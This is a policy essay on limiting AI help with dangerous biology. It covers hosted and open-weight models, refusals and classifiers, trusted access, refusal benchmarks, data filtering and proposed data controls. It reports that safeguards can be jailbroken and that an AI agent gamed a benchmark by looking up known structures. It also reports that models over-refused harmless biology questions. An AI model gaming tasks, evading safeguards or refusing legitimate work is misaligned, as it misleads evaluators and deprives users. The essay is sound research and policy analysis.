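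Export law and the Australia Group's rules on training already treat teaching differently from publishing. By the same reasoning, a government could leave biology papers unrestricted but restrict an AI model that teaches people to carry out the work described in those papers.

Replacing a human coach with a model also removes a person who might notice something odd. Colleagues who helped each other with PCR knew who they were helping and usually what the experiment was for, even though they weren't looking out for weapons. The company behind a hosted model can check the coaching messages for signs of misuse, but with an open-weight model, the user may be the only person who sees them.

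## Biology help from a model its developer hosts

Step 3 of the argument, that help from an AI model is like a published method, fits hosted models badly. A biologist who learned PCR in 1988 could use it for the rest of a career without contacting Cetus again. Someone who uses a hosted model has to send a request to the developer's computers each time they want help, and the developer can refuse any request.

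### The comparison with PCR

| | PCR | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a user must ask each time | Nobody | The developer, or a cloud company that runs the model |
| Whether anyone can withdraw access | In law a patent owner could forbid its use, but laboratories kept the method and the supplies | Yes, from one customer or from everyone, within hours |
| Who has a record of use | The laboratory, in its notes and published papers | The developer, which can keep every request and answer |
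| Number of suppliers | Many makers of machines and enzymes, and laboratories could make both themselves | About ten major developers, with fewer at the leading edge |
| Cost of a copy | A photocopy of the paper, plus ordinary supplies | Users can't copy the model, but can copy any answer for nothing |
| Breadth of the help | Copying DNA, from any organism | Advice on most of biology, including planning, troubleshooting and design |

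A law on hosted models would be easier to apply than a law on PCR because it needs to cover only a few companies. A PCR law would have had to cover every maker of thermal cyclers and every laboratory that purified its own Taq.

Because a hosted model helps with many topics, its developer can have it refuse one and still answer questions about the others, whereas a supplier of Taq had no way to block only the dangerous work. But that breadth also makes control harder, because the developer first has to tell the topics apart across all of biology, however users word their questions.

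### Trained refusals and classifiers

Developers use several layers of control, starting with the model itself. During training, a developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, so the finished model tends to decline similar ones. It will still sometimes answer a request it should have declined.

Classifiers are programs, often smaller AI models, that add a separate check by screening a request before the main model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, and can decide what happens when it flags something. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases without this rerouting, although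 some researchers complained that it hampered legitimate work.

Two imperfect checks can be much better than one. If the trained refusals miss one harmful request in 10, the classifiers miss one in 20, and the misses are independent, only one harmful request in 200 gets past both. The misses are probably not independent, though, because both checks may leave out a topic that the developer never recognised as dangerous. And even if the chance is only one in 200 per attempt, someone who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one request past both checks.

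Anthropic expects its limits to fail in the strict sense that somebody will get round them, but it is trying to prevent the broader kind of failure, in which they make almost no difference. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote in June that it suspected no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It thought that people would probably even find a universal jailbreak in time, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to detect and shut down the ones that worked.

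### Account checks

A developer can notice a persistent user only if it can link that user's requests, which accounts let it do. It can see that the same customer has made 200 attempts, whereas Cetus never learned what anyone did with a tube of Taq. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, a change that it said had real drawbacks with customers. The company probably could not have caught the researchers who asked for help with dangerous viruses in 2026 if their messages had not passed through its computers.

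A developer learns much less about who the customer is from an ordinary account. This became clear on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more capable and more restricted model. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing both models for every customer. The order was the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI models, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

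As far as Anthropic could tell, the order had nothing to do with biology. The company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and it thought the problem was much too small to justify a recall. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, though S&P Global describes the reversal as partial.

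Nobody could have withdrawn PCR from thousands of laboratories in an evening, even if Roche had won every case it brought. But Anthropic had to shut out its American customers along with its foreign ones, because telling them apart was too difficult at that scale, according to S&P Global. A company that can't reliably tell what country its customers come from probably can't tell which of them are virologists either.

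### Trusted access

Trusted access deals with this by finding out much more about a smaller group of users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes one example, a model for biology and drug discovery available only to organisations that pass a review. They must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting. OpenAI started with business customers in the United States in April and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

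Anyone who could pay Roche's prices had permission to do PCR research. By contrast, buying a subscription does not automatically give customers access to GPT-Rosalind, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

A related programme, announced in May, gives people who work on defence against disease access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company sponsors access for vetted developers who are building tools for work such as early detection of outbreaks. It also admits selected US government and allied teams, and CEPI, an international coalition that works on vaccines against epidemics. The programme is meant to let defenders benefit first. A head start of several months could still be valuable if attackers eventually get similar help elsewhere.

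During the 2012 influenza dispute, nobody could quickly set up a system to vet public health laboratories and send them the withheld details. OpenAI has now built a similar system for its own model. It doesn't report in either announcement how many applicants it has turned down, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the vetting is.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a more detailed scheme for hosted biological design tools. They argue that checking a tool's output cannot be enough, because nobody can reliably predict from a new protein's sequence whether it is dangerous. They therefore borrow from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

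A researcher would apply through a university, company or other research institution, which would confirm who they are and vouch for their purpose. The tool's host would decide which institutions to trust, with stricter standards for riskier tools, and would turn away anyone on a government exclusion list. An independent researcher could get access if an institution agreed to sponsor them.

Software would then compare each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A person would check any match against the user's stated purpose. Someone developing an influenza vaccine has a good reason to produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, but someone who claims to be studying mitochondria does not. The host would also watch for odd patterns over longer periods. A person would have to approve any suspension. An institution that kept vouching for problem users could lose access for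 all its staff. Hosts could also share lists of people they had banned.

The scheme uses knowledge that a developer lacks. A university can easily confirm that someone works there and has a laboratory, and it has a lot to lose by vouching carelessly. The scheme also needs no new law. But it is better at keeping out strangers than at catching insiders, and some of the people Anthropic caught in 2026 were researchers. A busy institution might also vouch for anyone on its payroll. Even a laboratory at a respected university can break the rules, as one in San Francisco did when it violated the NIH guidelines in 1977.

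Feldman and colleagues distinguish specialist tools from general chatbots, which many people outside research have good reasons to use. If everyone who asked a chatbot about biology needed an employer to vouch for them, most schoolchildren and patients would be shut out. A developer could instead let everyone ask about ordinary biology and vet only those who ask about riskier topics.

### How consistently models refuse

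SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, built a test around this idea. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 questions into three tiers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review.

| Tier | Questions | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow set of the highest-risk topics | 249 | Refuse, except for specially vetted people who test safeguards |
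| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern: risky topics with legitimate uses | 149 | Answer verified researchers and refuse everyone else |
| Related Biology: harmless topics, including basic questions about risky ones | 144 | Answer everyone |

The researchers asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. They counted a refusal when the developer's filters blocked the request or when the reply lacked the requested substance. Across the two riskier tiers, the refusal rate ranged from about 6% for the most permissive model to 96% for the strictest. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but the strictest models refused a noticeable share of those too.

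Anthropic's most capable models refused the most, while some of its smaller ones refused far less. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the company putting its strongest protections on its most capable models. That makes sense if those models would give the most help.

The wide variation between models weakens the advantage of having few suppliers. A strict company can't keep an answer from someone who can get it from a laxer one, and at least one of the 52 models answered nearly every risky question. The most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight, so their answers may have been less useful. But several leading hosted models also answered a fair share of the risky questions.

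Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so the refusal rate sets an upper limit on how much information a model could give away but doesn't measure uplift. They also asked only single questions and did not try jailbreaks or other languages, so a high score doesn't show that a model would keep refusing a determined user. Several AI firms helped fund the test's development. According to the paper, the funders had no say in the questions or the analysis.

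When the researchers retested four leading models in July, weeks after the first run, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate had risen from 46% to 74%, and nearly all its refusals now came from a filter outside the model. It still answered almost all the harmless questions. Google had apparently added or tightened a classifier on a model that people were already using, which Cetus could not have done with PCR.

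SecureBio has since started to run the test regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes two changes from the autumn:

- **Claude Opus 5.5** answered 37% of the harmless questions on 29 October and 57% a week later, while its refusal rate on the risky ones stayed near 99%.
- **Grok 4.7** refused 88.5% of the risky questions in early October and about 80% a month later.

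Both changes came from the outside filters. Developers can evidently loosen safeguards as quickly as they tighten them, and the public may never find out unless someone keeps testing.

The middle tier would also depend on trusted access working well, and Marshall and colleagues doubt that trusted access is ready. People can share passwords, institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff, and checking someone's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do.

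### An assessment before release

SecureBio also tests some models before the public can use them. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an OpenAI model that came out on 17 November. OpenAI gave the testers access three weeks earlier and supplied several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on, so they could examine the safeguards separately.

On one set of high-risk tasks, the versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment. An early version with its classifiers switched off rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused consistently under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

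Because the classifiers would have blocked these requests from ordinary users anyway, a test of the finished product alone would have missed the weakness in the model's own training. That weakness could have mattered if somebody had found a way past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. So a developer that offers trusted access may depend most on trained refusals with the users who get the most help.

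SecureBio found the problem only because OpenAI gave it a version without some of its safeguards. To know whether the layers work, a regulator needs similar cooperation, or the power to demand it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Promega had no commercial reason to check what its customers did with Taq, but the European Union has tried to give AI companies a reason to check what theirs do. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce the biological risks from those models. The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

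A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. A company that doesn't sign must meet the legal duties another way, and the European Commission uses the code as a guide to judge whether the company has done so.

These rules may not cover the specialist tools. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) found the Act's wording ambiguous for biological models such as ESM3, which works with proteins. They think the duties should apply to such models, because developers would then have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

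Even where the duties clearly apply, developers have a lot of freedom in how they meet them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, makes three criticisms of the current system:

- Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so nobody can easily compare their results. One company's "uplift" may be measured against the internet alone and another's against an older model.
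- Most evaluations look at the version for the general public and pay less attention to trusted access, which may change the risk.
- Regulators can't see much of how a company monitors and responds to new biological risks, either before or after release.

SecureBio's results support the last two points. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved very differently with its classifiers off, and several models' refusal rates changed substantially within weeks. An assessment of the public version on release day would have missed both.

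GovAI wants developers to test their trusted-access versions, report uplift in a standard format, and say in advance what they will do when a model reaches each capability threshold. It also wants them to report how well their safeguards resist misuse, and to set up procedures for monitoring models and handling incidents after release. Some of these measures would need new guidance from the EU's AI Office or a revised code. The AI Office has hired a consortium that includes GovAI and SecureBio to help it evaluate such risks, according to SecureBio (2026), so both organisations have a stake in more testing.

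### Copying the answers

Refusals and classifiers can't control an answer once the user has received it. The user can save it, email it or post it online, just as biologists could photocopy the PCR protocol. Closing the user's account doesn't delete those copies. Trusted access has the same limit, since an approved scientist can share an answer with a colleague who wouldn't have been approved.

A leaked answer matters more when more people could use it. PCR's instructions were worth copying because they worked for nearly any piece of DNA. An explanation of why one student's cells died is of little use to anyone else. A general plan for a whole project would be much more like the PCR protocol, so developers have the most reason to check such a plan before they release it.

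A copied answer also doesn't include the coaching that a model can offer when an experiment fails. Most of the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial failed at the harder tasks even though they could use the whole internet. People might eventually save enough answers to cover the common mistakes, but those answers wouldn't include advice on what to try next after a new result.

Step 3 is therefore roughly true of a hosted model's answers but false of the model itself. The developer can't control an answer once it has given it out, but it can still control how the model answers later requests.

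### Publishing what a model finds

Some answers contain new findings, which the developer may choose to publish. Anthropic had two of its models design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Adaptyv said the models did at least as well as human experts on many tasks. Adaptyv and Anthropic then released the sequences and test results on an open database, so anyone can now use the designs without a Claude account.

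A scientist who describes unpublished work to a hosted model has to trust the company with it, and the logs that help the company catch misuse may make the company harder to trust. Cetus's customers had no reason to fear that it would use their results, because it never saw what they were copying.

Before a developer publishes a finding, it is in much the same position that *Science* and *Nature* were in with the influenza papers. Few people have the text, and the developer can still withhold it or share it only with people it has vetted. Once the finding is public, it can spread as PCR did.

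## Biology help from models anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has about as little control over them as *Science* had over its 1985 PCR paper. Step 3 of the argument, that help from an AI model is like a published method, is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. But before anyone can download the model, the developer still decides what it learns and whether to publish it.

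### What a published model has in common with PCR

A model's weights are a computer file, so every copy works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make. Nobody can recall the copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can't guarantee that users will install a corrected version. Google could apparently tighten the filter on Gemini 3.1 Pro for all its users within weeks. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a safer version too, but users can keep the old one.

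The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that when people run a model on their own computers, nobody can detect misuse, enforce safeguards or check what they use it for. This slightly overstates the problem, because the largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.2 terabytes even at four bits each. Many people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which can check requests and close accounts. But a user who dislikes the company's rules can take the same weights to another company or run the model on rented computers.

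A downloaded model is easier to start using than PCR was. A biologist who read about PCR in 1986 still had to obtain enzyme and primers and get the reaction to work, whereas a model works once someone has loaded it onto a suitable computer. Its users still need a laboratory to act on much of its advice.

### Who can make the first copy

Many laboratories could have invented PCR, because its components had been available for years, but very few organisations can train a leading general model. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes that training one takes huge amounts of data and a world-class computing cluster, which may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

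Technologies that depend on scarce physical ingredients are easier to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which warns against drastic measures on AI, accepts that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Training the best AI models similarly depends on advanced chips. Toner thinks export controls on chips could limit how many organisations can build the largest clusters, but would not stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement.

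A government that wants to influence what developers publish therefore has to deal with only a few of them. But nearly all of them would have to cooperate, because one release is enough to let anyone download a model with the ability in question. Suppose five developers have a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an 80% chance of deciding not to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Real decisions aren't independent, since a company whose rivals have already published has less reason to hold back.

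The developers also answer to different governments. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have published weights in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have done so in China. A rule in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to release similar models.

### How far open-weight models trail in biology

Open-weight models are probably about three to seven months behind the best hosted models in biology. That range is inferred mostly from measurements of other abilities, because there doesn't seem to be a published estimate in months for biology alone.

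In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a finding by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky biology tasks in the evaluation.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that hosted models had already achieved. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* cites an estimate of about four months from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, but notes that the estimate uses a generous definition of catching up.

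The gap in cybersecurity seems to be a little longer. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared a newer open model with the hosted ones and found a similar gap.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
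| Biology and cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" | The Next Web |
| General, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, first half of 2026 | Best available | About 4 months | *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

Tests of biology alone show that open-weight models trail hosted ones, but not how far behind they are in time. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reach the results of biomedical studies published after the models were trained. Given data and software, four hosted models passed an average of 89% of the tasks, and four open-weight models averaged 70%. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, passed 81.3%, compared with 94.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about three tasks because the test had only 25. GLM 5.3 also beat one of the hosted models,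 GPT-6 Luna.

On some biology tests the gap has been much smaller. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes OpenAI's check of gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may not distinguish well between models this strong.

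Anthropic judged in late September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. If open-weight models lag by the same three to seven months in biology, one of similar ability would appear between about the end of 2026 and April 2027.

Some would-be attackers might still not have it by then. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between releases from the time a particular person takes to switch to a substitute. Someone might not know that a new open model is good at biology, or might not have the money to run it. The delay could also be much shorter than the lag if a less strict hosted model already answers the question.

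### Biological design tools

Hardly any of these limits on who can make the first copy apply to design tools, which are much smaller than leading language models. The largest model in a recent AISI experiment on protein tools had 3 billion parameters, 1/800 as many as Qwen3.8-2.4T. At four bits each, those parameters would take up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits easily on an ordinary laptop.

Many research groups can therefore afford to build design tools, and most of them expect to share their work. Halstead attributed this openness to strong open-science norms in biomedicine and wrote that the vast majority of the most advanced tools were open for anyone to download, modify and run. Halstead warned that developers might move to another country to avoid regulation. Moving would be far easier for a small laboratory than for a company with an enormous data centre.

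Rules based on the size of a training run also tend to miss these tools. An earlier US rule required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations, but only three publicly known models exceeded that when Halstead wrote. However, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an older analysis, found that the computing used to train models of biological sequences had risen by an average of 8 to 10 times a year over six years.

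Biological AI models are less open than Halstead's description suggests. Only about 23% of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, had open weights, while 58% came with the code to run them and 46% with their training data. Both accounts may be right, because Halstead was describing the most advanced tools and the survey covers a much wider range. Published training data can also partly make up for missing weights, since another group could use it to train its own model.

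Safeguards on these tools are rare. Among the most notable models in the survey, 95% of leading language models had some safeguard, compared with 1.4% of biological models of other kinds.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that a growing number of companies sell biological design through a website or another online service, so customers get the results without receiving the model weights. According to NTI, a disadvantage of limiting access is that outsiders know less about what the models can do.

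Keeping a tool's weights private may not protect it if its developer describes it in a paper. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), researchers from AISI and SecureBio tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild three biological tools from published descriptions. They gave the agents the original training data, a time limit and no internet access. Two of the four agents ran on open-weight models.

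On the one ability the researchers scored, all four agents roughly matched the simplest tool, a molecular design program whose owner has never released the code. Some also matched a well-known protein design tool, but none clearly reproduced the most complex of the three. One agent got high scores on that tool by looking up known protein structures, which was not the task. The agents may also have memorized parts of the two open-source tools during training, so the results may overstate how well they could reproduce an unfamiliar tool.

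Cetus's plan to sell sealed tubes of PCR reagents had a similar weakness, because a customer could have worked out the contents. But the agents in this experiment started with the training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not test whether the agents could rebuild the tools without that data, which a developer can keep private even after publishing a paper.

### Leaving data out of training

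A developer who plans to publish a model can try to prevent it from learning something dangerous. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, repeats a proposal to leave the riskiest abilities out of widely available models, especially open-weight ones, and offer them only to accredited researchers. The main way to leave an ability out is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer removes sensitive material from the training data before training the model.

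Filtering training data has worked fairly well in language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about risky biology topics and trained models that knew much less about those topics, with no loss of general ability. Anthropic's researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that this cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, without reducing its useful abilities. For example, if guessing would score 25% and the unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%.

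The developers of Evo 2, a prominent published model, used the same method. Evo 2 learns from genomes, the complete DNA of organisms, much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finished model was poor at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans. The developers could publish the weights and still withhold much of that one ability, which Cetus had no way of doing with PCR.

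It is hard to tell from Evo 2 alone how much the filtering achieved, because nobody has an otherwise identical model trained on the viral genomes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues solved this problem by training matching models in an AISI study from October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used the design of the protein model ESM2 in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

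The researchers trained some of the models on the full collection of proteins. For the others, they removed nested sets of proteins. The smallest set contained only proteins from viruses that infect humans, a larger one contained all viral proteins, and the largest also contained closely related proteins from other organisms.

In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The score was the correlation between each ranking and the order found in laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect match. Removing all viral proteins lowered the largest model's average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. The next largest model lost 0.068, and the smaller ones showed no clear loss.

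Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models because, without it, they did better on viral proteins than smaller ones. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered models by 0.071. On other proteins, the improvements were nearly equal, at 0.232 and 0.231.

A different test measured how well the models could identify which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The largest filtered model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 points on the rest. So the filter removed a good part of the targeted ability with almost no harm to other work on proteins, but scientists who study viruses would lose a useful tool.

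The study has several limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single design that is relatively weak on viral proteins, and found that most of the loss in performance was on one family of viruses. They measured how well the models made predictions, not how much harm anyone could do with them. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), filtering is effective and selective, but the protection may not survive further training.

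One result is more encouraging for anyone who wants to control the data itself. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the models mostly did worse on those families and not on others. The models apparently needed data about a family to predict its proteins well, and could not learn to do so from other biological data.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Filtering depends on each developer choosing to do it. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed restricting a small class of data before any developer can train on it. At a conference held 50 years after the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, more than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data.

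The proposal sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model might learn from them. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
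| BDL-2 | Properties such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Properties such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | Changes that would make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones |

BDL-0 data would stay completely open. Each higher level would have stricter controls, such as identity checks, records of who opened the data, and limits on how much one person can download. Scientists would work with the most sensitive data inside a secure research environment. They would send their software to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. If they trained a model there on the riskiest data, they could not take its weights out.

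English health researchers already use OpenSAFELY, a system of this kind, to analyse medical records without taking copies. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried such a system for very large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters.

The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, because public data are as hard to recall as the PCR protocol. This limits what the plan could achieve, since most of the protein data that design tools learn from are already public. The plan would matter most if the abilities people worry about depend on laboratory measurements that nobody has made yet. Relatively few laboratories can make such measurements, so restricting their data could work.

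Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, as well as their sequences, to learn the most worrying things, but they acknowledge that this is uncertain. Some existing models predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone, and the levels would need revision if future models could do much more with such limited data. The AISI results support the general idea that specific data matter, but the researchers filtered sequences and did not test the kind of measurement that the higher levels cover.

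Restricting data could also be dangerous during an epidemic, when scientists everywhere need to compare results quickly. The proposal would therefore lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Its authors also argue that good data controls would make open models easier to justify, because developers could worry less about publishing a model if the riskiest data were not freely available.

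### What a delay has to achieve

If open-weight models catch up within months, limits on hosted models can delay access to an ability but can't permanently deny it to everyone. Opponents of these limits often argue that delay is all they achieve.

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind that claim. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever models are currently the best, from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Policies to prevent biological attacks are of the second kind, because a model that is good enough to help someone make a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out.

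As Dean Ball also argued, a given level of AI ability soon becomes ordinary. Toner writes that a job that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She thinks trying to stop the spread of AI abilities indefinitely would become more and more invasive and still fail.

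But Toner doesn't conclude that delay is worthless. She calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In biology, she suggests using it to:

- screen access to important materials and services, such as DNA synthesis
- develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, and the capacity to produce them quickly
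- stockpile protective equipment
- improve the detection and monitoring of disease.

Toner isn't a biosecurity specialist and offers this as a sketch. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks and against attackers who never use AI. A year earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made the related argument that controlling who has AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses, so governments should work to reduce the harm that a given spread of AI would cause.

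A delay protects people only if someone uses it to prepare. Mullis had the idea for PCR more than two and a half years before Cetus published it, but nobody spent that time preparing for misuse, because nobody expected any. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* sets a useful standard. Anyone who claims that a restriction gains time should say whom it delays, what those people could use instead, and what protection will be ready and when.

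By that standard, the open-weight lag alone is too short. The new US policy on DNA screening takes about 11 months to come fully into force, which is longer than any lag in the table above. A government that began writing such a policy only after a hosted model showed a dangerous ability would probably finish after open-weight models had caught up.

The period can be longer if people see the danger coming. Toner thought in 2025 that it had already begun for models that could help beginners make known pathogens, since OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. If open-weight models reach that level in early 2027, governments will have had well over a year to prepare, but they started some of the work late. The US screening policy dates only from November 2026. Britain announced its AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, on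 24 October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

Toner supports two ways of gaining more time. One is to continue releasing the most capable models privately first and publishing equivalents later. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities sooner, and for this she recommends uplift trials like those companies have begun to run.

Biological design tools often have no such period. When a university group announces and publishes a new tool on the same day, the tool is widely available as soon as it appears. The only warning then comes from forecasts, or from a decision to hold something back, such as the weights or the new data the tool would need. An idea like the Biosecurity Data Levels could therefore matter more for these tools than any limit on hosted language models.

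Toner doesn't promise that any of this will be enough. Progress could be so fast that several new threats arrive together, or the necessary defences could take too long to build. She also worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much more capable. Attackers could then gain the new ability without waiting for another release, and defenders would have almost no time to respond.

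## What restriction costs and what it buys

A limit on AI help with biology can prevent a lot of harm even if some people get round it. This is an objection to step 4 of the argument from PCR, which is that such limits will fail and that a limit that fails is not worth having. Whether a limit is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it blocks.

### What free use of PCR produced

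PCR shows how much research can be lost by restricting a tool. According to the National Research Council, Tom Caskey told the 1996 workshop on research tools that the Human Genome Project "really would be undoable" without free access to PCR. Roche was collecting royalties at the time, so by "free" Caskey presumably meant open to everyone, not free of charge. The project also owed much of its success to automated sequencing machines.

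PCR also made some research possible for the first time, such as measuring gene activity in a single cell. Doctors use PCR-based tests to measure how much HIV is in a patient's blood and see whether treatment is working. Forensic laboratories use PCR to identify people from tiny traces of blood.

PCR's most important use may have come in 2020, when a method that a cautious regulator might have restricted in the 1980s became one of the main defences against the COVID-19 pandemic. Within days of Chinese scientists releasing the virus's genome, a laboratory in Berlin had designed a PCR test for it. Laboratories around the world already had the machines and trained staff, so many could start testing with little more than new primers.

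US rules on PCR tests for the coronavirus show how a restriction can do harm. For most of February 2020, the only authorised test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and many of its kits had a faulty component. Regulators did not let other qualified laboratories use their own tests until the end of the month. The rules were meant to keep out inaccurate tests, but they also held back competent laboratories during an emergency.

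Some of these benefits would have survived a licensing system for PCR, because hospitals and genome centres would surely have got licences. But delays and refusals would have prevented other work. A regulator in 1986 would probably have greatly underestimated that loss, because nobody expected PCR to become so useful so quickly.

### Restricting PCR in 1986

*Science* had published the method by 1986, so to restrict PCR a government would have had to control the supplies or the users. The supplies were a poor choice because biologists also used them for other work. Primers were the best candidate among them, since a primer's sequence gives a clue to what the buyer wants to copy. But some laboratories made their own primers, and the databases of the time held too few sequences for a supplier to recognise most targets.

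Conditions on research grants would have been more practical. NIH already had such rules for recombinant DNA, and similar ones for PCR would have covered most American university laboratories, though they would also have required paperwork for thousands of harmless experiments. They would not have covered private companies or the Soviet Union, which was secretly running a huge biological weapons programme and whose scientists could read about PCR in *Science*.

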